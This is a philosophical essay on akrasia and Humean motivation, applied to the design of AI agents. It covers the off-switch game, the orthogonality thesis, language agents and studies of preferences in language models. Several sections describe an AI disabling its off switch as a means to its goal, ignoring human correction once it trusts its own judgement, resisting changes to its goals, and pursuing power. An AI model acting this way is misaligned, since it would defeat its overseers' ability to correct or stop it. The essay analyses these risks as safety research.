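The theory has more trouble if the lasting strength of Howard's aversion is 9. Refusing is then rational according to Sinhababu, because 9 is more than 8, yet Howard may still sincerely judge that a long life is the greater good. Sinhababu has explained how people can act against their lasting desires, but akrasia is acting against one's own *judgement*, and a person can do one without the other. He may not mind this, since he is sympathetic to Nomy Arpaly's arguments that an akratic action can be rational. But many people will think Howard is irrational to refuse when he admits that a long life is the greater good, however strong his aversion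 is.

The strength of a lasting desire is also hard to determine. If Howard books the appointment a month in advance, his aversion may be weak, or the needle may just be too far off to frighten him. The smoker's avoidance of bars is clearer evidence, because he is taking steps against one of his own desires.

Korsgaard anticipated this kind of reply, and objects that if people ought to follow their "real" desires rather than the ones that win, this is a further requirement of reason, beyond taking the means to one's ends. Sinhababu sees no reason why a Humean must identify the rational action with the one a person performs. He admits that Humeans would have to do so if they relied on the traditional argument that having a reason requires a desire because it requires motivation, and motivation requires a desire. He gives up that argument and defends the Humean theory of reasons by arguing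 that it fits our judgements about particular cases well.

This answers the charge that Humeans leave no room for irrational action. It also gives up the theory's apparent ability to derive reasons from facts about motivation, which attracted many people to it. The judgements Sinhababu relies on don't clearly favour his side. Most people would agree that walking into a smoky bar gives the smoker no better reason to smoke, but a rationalist can explain this by saying that smoking is still bad for him.

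Sinhababu allows for other kinds of irrational action. Depression may prevent someone from acting on her strongest lasting desire, and an impulsive person may act on a weak desire before a stronger one has any effect. Korsgaard's own theory may have more trouble explaining such action. *Agency and Responsibility* argues that her account of agency is too restrictive to make sense of irrational or immoral action.

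### The tortoise and the missing step

It is tempting to think that a person who judges an act best and doesn't do it lacks some further judgement, such as "I ought to act on this". Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) shows what is wrong with the same idea about belief. The Tortoise accepts two premises:

- **A.** If two things are each equal to a third, they are equal to one another.
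- **B.** Two sides of a certain triangle are each equal to some third thing.

Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept the conclusion, Z, that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise says it does not yet accept that Z must be true if the premises, A and B, are true. Achilles asks it to grant this too, and writes it down as C. The Tortoise can then ask why it should accept Z given A, B and C, so Achilles has to add D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. When the narrator comes back months later, they have reached a thousand and one steps and the Tortoise has still not accepted Z.

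A and B already entail Z, so adding C does not strengthen the argument. The Tortoise has all the premises it needs but does not draw the conclusion. According to Engel (2004), in *Dummett, Achilles and the Tortoise*, Gilbert Ryle responded that knowing a rule of inference is knowing *how* to do something, not knowing that one more proposition is true.

Simon Blackburn's 1995 essay *Practical Tortoise Raising* gave the puzzle a practical form. Suppose Anna's alarm has rung, and she accepts that it would be best to get up now. Her sister points out that she ought to act on that judgement. Anna agrees and stays in bed. Her sister adds that she ought to act on this second judgement as well, and Anna agrees again. However many such premises she accepts, she can still stay in bed. Blackburn thinks this supports Hume, because something other than accepting propositions has to move her.

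*La logique peut-elle mouvoir l'esprit?* (2010) compares the two regresses and concludes that no norm of reasoning or conduct can by itself "make the mind move", a conclusion it calls Humean. *Constructivism and particularism* also holds that Carroll's lesson applies to practical as much as to theoretical reasoning.

But if the lesson applies equally to belief and action, it gives Hume less support than Blackburn suggests. People regularly infer Z from A and B, and few philosophers conclude that they need a desire to do so. A Kantian can say that rational people are disposed to act on their judgements, just as they are disposed to believe what follows from their other beliefs. The regress shows that the last step is not another judgement, since even accepting the premise "I want to get up" would not get Anna out of bed. It does not show that the step requires a desire.

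The same regress is easy to build in a BDI program. A programmer could give the robot these beliefs:

```
best(fetch(medicine)).
should_act_on(best(fetch(medicine))).
should_act_on(should_act_on(best(fetch(medicine)))).
```

The robot will not move, however many lines like these the programmer adds. It needs a recipe that turns the first belief into a goal:

```
+best(fetch(Item)) : true <- !have(Item).
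```

Even this recipe has no effect until the interpreter selects it and carries out its steps. In Rao and Georgeff's loop, a procedure called `execute()` carries out actions. It is part of the program that runs the agent, not one of the agent's beliefs, and it works without any belief that it ought to run. If someone deleted the line that calls it, the agent could have all the right beliefs and intentions and never act. A designer could store the interpreter's own rules as data, but another program would then have to run them.

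The robot's `execute()` runs whatever action is due, but Anna can agree with an intention that is due and still stay in bed. To model her, a designer would have to add something that competes with her intentions for control of her actions.

### Akrasia and weakness of will

Richard Holton distinguishes weakness of will from akrasia, though philosophers have often used the two terms for the same thing. On his account, weak-willed people are too ready to revise their resolutions, which are intentions they formed to withstand later temptation. The table shows how one can occur without the other when Anna stays in bed.

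| | She still thinks she ought to get up | She now thinks it is best to stay in bed |
|---|---|---|
| She gives up a resolution to swim too easily | Akratic and weak-willed | Weak-willed only |
| She never made a resolution | Akratic only | Neither |

In the top right-hand case, Anna resolved last night to swim. When the alarm rings, she tells herself that her back isn't so bad and that one morning will make no difference. She skips the swim because she now thinks that is best, so she is not akratic. But she made the resolution because she expected to have thoughts like these, and she gave it up as soon as she had them.

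Holton's definition depends on what counts as revising a resolution too easily. If Anna woke up with a fever, she would have a good reason to change her mind. Sinhababu's Susie, by contrast, gives in to pleading she had fully expected, so she seems weak-willed in Holton's sense even if she now sincerely believes that staying with Robert is best.

The two problems need different repairs in a program. If an agent drops its intentions too readily, its filter override is reopening questions in response to things the intention was meant to withstand, and the designer should make the override less sensitive. If the agent still ranks swimming first but does something else, the designer has to repair the connection between the ranking and what the agent executes. Changing the override will not help in that case, because the agent never reopened the question.

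### Robots and language models that act against their own conclusions

Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues, in *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof* (2014), asked whether a robot could show akrasia, or act against its own better judgment. They imagined a military robot that knows it ought not to harm prisoners in revenge, wants to refrain, and decides to harm them anyway. They thought that only conscious persons could suffer full akrasia, but that a robot could have a purely intellectual version, which they described in a formal logic. Their work is a useful warning to designers, but a logical definition can't show how often real systems behave this way.

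*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured something similar in a language model. The task was a multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between buttons that give random rewards. Some buttons give more on average, so the agent has to balance pressing the best button it has found against trying others.

They told Gemma2 27B, a model that Google released in 2024, to write out a standard method for this task, calculate the values it needed, and act on them. The method is called upper confidence bound (UCB). In its usual form, it gives each button $a$ the value

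$$\bar{r}_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_a}}$$

Here $\bar{r}_a$ is the average reward from the button so far, $n_a$ is the number of times the agent has pressed it, and $t$ is the total number of presses. The second term is a bonus for buttons the agent knows little about. If, after ten presses, the red button has given an average reward of 0.5 over eight presses and the blue button 0.2 over two, red has a value of about 1.26 and blue about 1.72, so UCB chooses blue. If there is also a green button that the agent has never pressed, UCB chooses that first, because its bonus is infinite.

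The model played 64 bandits for 50 steps each. In 87% of cases, its written calculation correctly identified the button with the highest value. But Schmied and colleagues report that even when the calculation was correct, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time. It made the "greedy" choice, the best of the buttons it had already tried, 58% of the time (64% in their introduction).

By these definitions, the greedy and optimal choices can differ only when the highest value belongs to a button the model has not tried. In the example, the model would calculate that green was best and then press blue. This looks more like a failure to try new buttons than a general inability to act on conclusions. When Schmied and colleagues had the agent try every button at the start, the same model did almost as well as UCB, which supports this reading.

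Other explanations are possible. The 87% may overstate how well the model understood the method, because a calculation counted as correct if it picked out the right button, even if some of the other values were wrong. The greedy choice may also have served the model's overall aim of collecting rewards. In a separate test with 20 buttons, the two larger Gemma2 models lost less reward than UCB over 50 steps, because UCB spends so many of its steps trying every button once. Schmied and colleagues treat this as an artefact of the short test. But a model aiming for a high total after 50 steps might have had some reason to ignore UCB, although it would still have been disobeying its instructions.

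Habits from training may also keep a model from acting on its reasoning. The smallest Gemma2 model tended to copy whichever action appeared most often in its record of past moves, even when that action earned little reward. After many repetitions, it did this 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the largest model. Schmied and colleagues suspect that this tendency comes from the first stage of training, when language models learn by imitating text.

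Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the two smaller models on their own written reasoning, reinforcing choices that earned high rewards. After training, the smallest model tried 12% more of the buttons. Adding a bonus for pressing an untried button raised the share of buttons it tried from 50% to 70%. They conclude that training narrows the gap between knowing and doing. But these figures measure only exploration, which could increase without the model's actions matching its reasoning any better.

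Another remedy is to have a separate program carry out the model's plan, like the one tested in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* This is much like giving the model an `execute()` step. Gemma2 is far weaker than current models, so its error rates may be a poor guide to theirs. Schmied and colleagues expect their findings to apply to larger models but did not test any.

### Whether the model's reasoning was a judgement

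The model's behaviour counts as akrasia only if its written conclusion was a judgement about what to do. The instructions leave this unclear. If someone asks Anna to work out what her horoscope recommends, she can get the answer right without thinking she should follow it. The model's calculations show that it could work out what UCB recommended, but not that it had accepted UCB as a guide to action, even though its instructions told it to follow the method.

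A judgement also normally affects what a person does and thinks later. The models' written reasoning had some effect of this kind. With ten buttons, the two larger models tried about 65% of them when they wrote out their reasoning and 25% when they did not. But a model could choose well without written reasoning. When Schmied and colleagues trained a model to copy UCB's choices, it did about as well as UCB whether or not the examples included reasoning.

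The experiment also can't show where the process failed, because Gemma2 has no separate list of goals or intentions to inspect. The model produced text, and a simple program searched it for the name of a button and pressed that button, or pressed one at random if it found no valid choice. The researchers therefore knew what the model had concluded and which button it chose, but not whether anything like a desire or an intention came in between.

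A more direct test would be to change the numbers in the model's written calculation before it chose a button. If the choice stayed the same regardless, the calculation would not count as a judgement. If the choice usually followed the new numbers, but the model still avoided untried buttons, it would be more reasonable to say that the model had judged one button best and pressed another.

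## What the Humean account implies for the design of artificial agents

Philosophers disagree about whether reasoning could give an agent a new final desire. The designer of an artificial agent chooses its initial desires and what can change them later, and so must decide whether the agent's reasoning can add a final desire. The table compares three designs.

| Design | Where the final desire comes from | What can change it |
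|---|---|---|
| Fixed objective | The designer writes it | The designer, or the agent if a change would serve the objective |
| Uncertain objective | The designer tells the agent to satisfy people's preferences | Evidence changes the agent's view of what people prefer, but not its aim of satisfying them |
| Reason-assessed objective | The designer supplies a starting point | The agent's own reasoning about what is worth pursuing |

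### A fixed objective

In most AI research, the designer specifies an objective and the agent looks for the best way to achieve it. Stuart Russell, whose model of deliberation Schut and Wooldridge adapted, calls this the "standard model". Much like people in Hume's account, the agent reasons only about means, but it has one objective rather than many passions.

Stating an objective precisely enough is hard. Wright and Sparks (2023) note in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* that Russell calls this difficulty the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. If Anna tells her robot only to get a novel as fast as possible, she has given it no reason to wait its turn in the queue.

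A capable agent with a fixed objective may also have a reason to stop people from switching it off. Suppose the robot values delivering the novel at 10 and thinks there is a 20% chance that Anna will switch it off on the way. Leaving its off switch alone is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, while disabling the switch is worth 10. Staying on is a means to delivering the book, so the robot doesn't need a survival instinct to prefer disabling the switch. In Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The Jason version of the robot would not disable its switch, because its programmer gave it no recipe for doing so, but an agent that constructs its own plans might work out how.

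### The off-switch game

Russell proposes that an agent should aim to satisfy people's preferences while being uncertain what those preferences are. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, uses a simple game to show why such an agent might not disable its off switch.

Suppose the robot finds an expensive signed copy of Anna's novel. It thinks there is a 60% chance that buying it would be worth +10 to her and a 40% chance that it would be worth −10. The robot has three options:

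- Buying the copy at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.
- Switching itself off, and so dropping the idea, is worth 0.
- Telling Anna its plan and letting her switch it off if she objects is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, provided she knows what she wants.

The robot therefore gains 4 by waiting for Anna instead of buying the copy immediately. If she presses the switch, it learns that the purchase would have been bad for her, and it does not want to do what is bad for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never loses by deferring to a rational human, and that it gains whenever it is unsure whether the action would be good or bad. They compare this to the standard result in decision theory that free information never makes a rational decision worse in expectation.

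Besides being uncertain, the robot must treat Anna's choice as evidence. If it thought she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1 instead of 2, and it would do better to buy the copy at once.

People also make mistakes. Suppose Anna judges the purchase correctly with probability $q$, whether it is good or bad. Waiting for her is then worth

$$10(0.6q) - 10(0.4)(1-q) = 10q - 4$$

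This is more than 2 only if $q$ is greater than 0.6. More generally, if the possible gain and loss are equal and the robot assigns a probability $p$ of at least one half to the purchase being good, it should wait only if $q$ is greater than $p$. It should therefore defer to Anna only while it thinks her judgement is more reliable than its own.

That is sometimes the right policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But the same reasoning could lead a robot to ignore a competent adult whom it wrongly considers incompetent. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also stresses that the robot cannot always trust the human to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human's rationality is limited, the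 robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty is not always enough, though. In the example with Anna, a robot that was 60% sure would still ignore her if she was right 55% of the time.

The robot also has less reason to wait as it learns Anna's tastes. This is harmless if it has learned them correctly, but if it has become confident in a mistake, it will no longer wait for the correction it needs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a robot that knew her preferences perfectly might lack some fact she knows, for example that she already owns the book. The designer therefore has to keep the robot uncertain about the facts as well as her tastes.

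Russell's agent is still Humean. Its final desire is to satisfy Anna's preferences, and it combines this desire with beliefs about her to work out what to do. Someone who wants to give his sister a present she will like, but does not know her taste, is in the same position. When he learns that she hates scarves, he stops wanting to buy her one, but he still wants to please her. The robot's desire to buy the book depends on a belief about what is good for Anna, but Lewis's theorem about desires and beliefs does not rule this out, because the strength of the desire is an expected value and not simply the probability that buying the book is good.

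### An agent that assesses its own ends

Wright and Sparks think Russell is right to abandon fixed objectives but should have gone further. People sometimes want things that are not worth having, as Russell recognises. If Anna wanted her robot to help her humiliate a neighbour, a robot that only tried to discover and satisfy her preferences would have no objection of its own. It might refuse because the neighbour has preferences too, but then it would need a way to weigh one person's preferences against another's. Wright and Sparks want agents that can ask which ends there is good reason to adopt.

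They also think this would better explain why an agent should be uncertain. In Russell's design, uncertainty makes the agent safe to switch off, but they are unsure exactly what kind of uncertainty the agent needs. An agent that tries to find out what is worth doing has an obvious reason to be uncertain, because the question is difficult and it could get the answer wrong.

Some claim that a machine that efficiently pursues pointless ends is not really intelligent. This is a claim about how to use the word "intelligent". If a machine could outwit everyone in pursuit of a pointless end, denying that it was intelligent would not make it easier to stop.

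A more serious worry is that the designer cannot know what the agent will conclude. Smith's two excellent philosophers reasoned as well as they could, yet one became a utilitarian and the other did not. An agent that reasoned about ends might settle on an ethical view that its designer rejects, and the designer could not tell whether the agent had discovered something or made a mistake. The agent might also stop deferring to people. The reasoning behind the off-switch game implies that an agent that trusted its own moral judgement more than Anna's would have no reason to let her overrule it.

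The designer of an agent with a fixed objective relies on having chosen the right one. A designer several centuries ago might have given such an agent the values of people who burned witches. An agent able to assess its ends would at least have some chance of correcting them.

The designer also has to make the agent act on its conclusions because, as Carroll's tortoise shows, an agent can accept that an end is worth pursuing and still not pursue it. A designer could give the agent a ranking of outcomes that controls what it does. The agent would reason about which outcomes are valuable and store its conclusions, and a separate routine would change the ranking wherever it differed from those conclusions. A Humean could call this routine a standing desire to do what is worth doing.

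If the agent could alter its own code, it might also remove the routine. Suppose its initial ranking puts collecting rare books first. If it foresaw that further reflection would make it care less about books, and that its collection would then be smaller, the initial ranking would give it a reason to stop reflecting.

### Whether high intelligence can accompany any goal

Some people expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out what is right and do it, in which case the designer would not have to worry much about its initial goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that nobody should rely on this. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle accompany almost any final goal. His examples of such goals include counting the grains of sand on an island and making as many paperclips as possible. The argument has roughly this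 structure:

1. Intelligence is skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning.
2. An agent can use this skill to pursue almost any final goal.
3. Becoming more skilled need not give an agent a new motive strong enough to displace its original goal.
4. Therefore almost any level of intelligence can accompany almost any final goal.

The first premise is a definition, which Bostrom chose because this kind of skill determines how much an agent can do. The second premise needs minor exceptions, since a very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an agent that can modify itself and badly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

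Hume's views could support the third premise. Bostrom says the Humean theory of motivation would support the thesis by answering the objection that great intelligence might bring certain beliefs, perhaps about what is good, that would necessarily produce new motives. Answering this objection requires the claim that reasoning from beliefs alone cannot produce a new motive. It is not enough to claim that every action needs a desire as well as a belief, since Smith accepts this weaker claim and still thinks that beliefs can produce desires.

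Bostrom describes three ways in which his orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. The agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motive that its beliefs produced. It might be extremely intelligent without forming the beliefs that motivate by themselves. Or it might be so unlike a person that nothing in it corresponded to a belief or a desire.

Bostrom's appeal to overriding desires concedes little to Hume's opponents. If a strong enough desire for paperclips can always defeat the motive that comes from a moral belief, that motive is real but may never affect what the agent does. A Kantian who thinks a fully rational agent must give moral reasons priority will deny that any desire could always win in such an agent. Bostrom can reply that the paperclip agent might then not be fully rational but could still be intelligent as he defines it, which is all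 the orthogonality thesis requires.

Bostrom argues that Parfit's man who does not care about agony on future Tuesdays may be irrational but could still be excellent at planning. So the orthogonality thesis does not need the Humean claim that final desires are beyond rational criticism. Nor does it need the Humean theory of reasons, because a machine could have a reason to stop making paperclips and not respond to it.

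A blog essay from Oxford University Press (2015) contrasts "Humeanism about superintelligence" with the Kantian expectation that rational agents will converge on the same ends. It argues that the Humean view is reasonable because machines built to win wars, prove theorems or comfort lonely people are likely to differ much more than human beings do. If the Kantians are right and intelligence brings rationality, a machine that became much more intelligent would also become much more moral. But skill at planning may not bring the kind of rationality Kantians have in mind, and even if rationality limits what an agent can want, those limits may not coincide with morality.

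The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. Bostrom notes that it does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligent agent any particular goal. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending the claim that hostile AI is possible and then arguing as though they had shown that it is likely. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses a suitably modest version, on which training a very capable system does not *guarantee* that it will care about human welfare or dislike having power. A conclusion about danger requires the further premise that agents with most possible final goals would tend to seek power. Even then, the conclusion is only that nobody should be extremely confident, before deploying such an agent, that it will not seek power.

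### Müller and Cannon's objection

The usual argument that AI threatens human survival combines Bostrom's orthogonality thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim about control concerns *general* intelligence, which covers everything people can think about, including ethics, while the thesis concerns *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to given ends.

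Müller and Cannon then try using the same sense of "intelligence" in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, they see no reason to believe the thesis, because people reflect on their goals and change them, and a superintelligence should be able to do the same. If both are about instrumental intelligence, they see no reason to expect a loss of control. A chess program plays better than any person but has no information about the world beyond the board. To be dangerous, it would have to take into account facts outside the game, such as that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon argue that a program able to do that should also be able to ask whether winning matters.

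Some critics of the usual account illustrate their objection with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary and vastly improved version of a program that plays the board game Go. On that account, the program can work out that it should rob a bank to bribe its opponent, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. The critics think this line between the thoughts it can and cannot have is arbitrary.

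Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligent agent could have all these thoughts and still keep its goal. For example, a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible might consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Since it has not changed its goal yet, it would compare the two by how many paperclips each choice would produce, and keeping its present goal would usually produce more.

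The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a machine built to make paperclips could not look beyond that goal and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had the simple goal of making paperclips. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This answer protects the example but makes it less informative, because the thesis is now partly true by definition. It also leaves open which kind of goal a real system would have, which a designer would want to know in advance.

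Häggström does accept that the paperclip machine could change its goal in special circumstances. A more powerful machine might offer to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it switches to preserving ecosystems, and to destroy every paperclip it can find if it refuses. Switching would then lead to more paperclips. Bostrom lists other cases, such as an agent that adopts the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trade with it, or one that drops part of a complicated goal because storing it takes more resources than it is worth. A Humean can accept all these cases, because in each the agent gives up or acquires a final desire for the sake of one it already has, as Anna might take up birdwatching to give her life more meaning.

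Häggström is less convincing when he explains why AlphaGo+++ would not conclude that killing everyone is bad. He suggests that for an agent that cares only about Go, "negative utility" means winning fewer games, so the statement that killing everyone has negative utility, other things being equal, is false. But the program could presumably understand what people mean when they call killing wrong, and might agree that it is wrong in that sense. Häggström then considers whether some moral claims are true whatever an agent's goals, and he accepts that this leaves part of the question unsettled.

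A Humean can answer more simply that AlphaGo+++ could believe that killing people is wrong and not care. Müller and Cannon reply that this possibility needs its own defence, and that anyone who assumes it no longer needs Bostrom's thesis. They are right that it needs a defence. But an agent that knew what was right and still pursued a terrible goal would combine great intelligence with a terrible goal, so assuming that such an agent is possible is one way of accepting the thesis.

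Müller and Cannon's objection succeeds against anyone who treats the thesis as obvious for every kind of intelligence. It also shows that designers should not expect moral reflection to make an agent safe. Müller and Cannon say that some arguments support the view that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligent being might accept them. They don't endorse this view, and they add that extinction might not involve harming anyone. Still, few designers would want to build a powerful agent that was undecided about whether humans should go extinct.

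### Recent versions of the dispute

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects Bostrom's thesis on different grounds. It argues that the separation of intelligence from values is an assumption of decision theory, which uses separate variables for what an agent knows and what it wants. In living things, intelligence and values developed together, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. On this view, scenarios in which a brilliant machine pursues a bizarre goal are highly unrealistic.

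This is a good reason not to assume that every intelligent system has a separate goal component that a designer could set to anything. We can infer less from it about which goals an intelligent system will have. Wolves and sheep, for example, both evolved to learn what they need to know to survive, but they want very different things. Bostrom's thesis is also about possible agents, and the history of living things doesn't show what someone could build deliberately.

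*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) accepts the thesis and bases a design proposal on it. Because intelligence "accepts a goal and optimizes within it", the paper proposes a separate layer to evaluate whether the goal is worth pursuing. This layer could stop the robot from pushing through the library queue. But it needs a standard for judging goals, and the designer must again choose whether to fix that standard, let the layer learn it from people, or let the layer reason about it. *Architectural Wisdom* also concedes that wisdom is currently harder to measure than intelligence, so it would be difficult to tell whether the layer was working.

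### Goals written in plain language

Whatever an agent's goals are, people can correct them more easily if they can find them. In a BDI program, the programmer can look up the agent's beliefs, goals and adopted plans. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) that agents built around large language models can offer a similar advantage. A language agent, in their sense, calls a language model repeatedly and stores its beliefs, goals and plans as ordinary sentences. It then behaves much as one would expect a person with those beliefs and desires to behave.

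Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's "Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe" argues that language agents help with three problems. First, a designer who trains an agent by reward may reward the wrong thing, whereas the designer of a language agent can state the goal in plain words. Second, an agent trained by reward may learn a goal that resembles the intended one in training but differs elsewhere. Third, people can read a language agent's goals and plans, but they cannot work out a neural network's goals and plans by reading the numbers inside it.

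Suppose Anna's robot is a language agent with a file that contains the instruction "Fetch the books Anna asks for, and spend no more than £20." She can raise the limit by editing the file. If the robot comes home without a book, she can read its plan and find that it believed the bookshop was closed. Both would be harder if the robot were a single network trained by trial and error.

The sentence in the file has no effect until the language model reads it. In Jason, the interpreter follows fixed rules, so the programmer knows how a goal leads to a choice of recipe. In a language agent, the model does much of the interpreter's work, and its training has given it tendencies of its own. If training had made it strongly inclined to please shopkeepers, the robot might regularly spend more than £20. The file would still describe what Anna wanted, but not what the robot was doing. In the button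 experiments, a model calculated which button was best and then pressed another, which shows that written reasoning can fail to guide action in the same way.

Anna could test the file by changing it. If the robot's spending followed the new limit in many shops, including when it had no sign that anyone was checking, she would have good evidence that the written goal controlled its behaviour. If only its explanations changed, the file would give her false reassurance. Even a successful test would cover only the cases she tried, but she would know what to test because she can read the goal. The advantage that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe is therefore real, but it depends on whether the model has preferences that compete with the written goal.

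### Whether trained models have stable preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences in 23 language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and made it choose one, then repeated the question with the order reversed.

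They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. In their statistical model, the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average $m$ with variance $v$. To compare outcomes $x$ and $y$, one divides the gap between their averages by the standard deviation of that gap:

$$z = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}$$

The model should then choose $x$ with probability $\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts $z$ into a number between 0 and 1. If the parrot has an average utility of 1 and the goldfish 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. If no set of utilities fits the choices well, the model's preferences are not coherent.

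The fit improved with model size, and larger models had fewer preference cycles, such as preferring a parrot to a goldfish, a goldfish to a hamster and a hamster to a parrot. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples contained a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, and these predictions were more accurate for larger models.

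Two further tests are closer to the idea of desire used in BDI systems. The first examined whether models value some outcomes as means to others. Mazeika and colleagues described situations that led to good or bad results with different probabilities. The larger the model, the more closely its utilities for these situations matched what they would lead to. This pattern disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic. The second test used open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. That is far better than chance when there are many paintings, but the measured preferences still failed to predict a large share of the answers.

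Mazeika and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The same model might deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly.

These exchange rates depend on how much a model responds to the number of lives, as well as on which country it prefers. Mazeika and colleagues fit the utility of $N$ lives with the curve $a \ln N + b$, where $a$ measures how much the number of lives matters and $b$ can differ between countries. If $a$ is 1, two countries' values of $b$ must differ by about 2.3 to produce a rate of ten to one. If $a$ is 0.1, a difference of 0.23 is enough. A model that paid little attention to the numbers and slightly preferred one country could therefore appear willing to sacrifice many lives for one. That would still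 be a fault, but a different one from valuing one life ten times as much as another.

Forcing a choice may also create preferences that the model would not otherwise express. Reversing the order of the options helps, because a model that always picked the first one would come out as indifferent. But it does not show what the model would have said if it could have answered "neither". In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that the cultural values language models express varied considerably with the format of the questions. Preferences can therefore be coherent within one format and still change in another.

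Coherence also has more than one explanation. Mazeika and colleagues argue that the models are not just repeating scattered opinions from their training data, since scattered opinions would not fit a single set of utilities so well. But a model might have learned to imitate a consistent character, which would make its choices coherent as long as it kept playing that character. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models have increasingly similar utilities, which they think is probably because their training data overlap. This similarity fits either explanation. Someone deciding how far to trust an agent has more reason to ask whether the character persists when the agent is working on a long task or following a goal written by someone else than whether the character is imitated.

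Mazeika and colleagues also measured whether models object to having their preferences changed. For pairs of outcomes, they described a future in which the model's preference between the two had reversed. Larger models tended to rate futures with more drastic reversals lower. Häggström would expect this of an agent that judges a new goal by its present one. However, the models were only comparing written descriptions, and Mazeika and colleagues say that the results do not show present models actively resisting change. Larger models were also more averse to gaining power by coercion, so not all the preferences that came with scale were dangerous.

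These preferences came from training, which resembles upbringing more than argument. None of the three designs quite describes this origin, since nobody wrote the preferences down as an objective and the models did not reach them by reasoning about what is worth wanting. Mazeika and colleagues accordingly propose to change the preferences by further training. They simulated a citizens' assembly using profiles drawn from US census data, and trained a model to match the assembly's preferences. The model's political bias fell, and the change carried over to situations outside the training.

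A Humean would not be surprised that training could change a model's final desires where argument might not. But Mazeika and colleagues measured the change by asking the model to choose between descriptions of outcomes. To find out whether its desires had changed in the sense that matters for design, a designer would have to give the retrained model money, tools and a task, and see whether it acted on its new preferences when its old ones would have led it to act differently.
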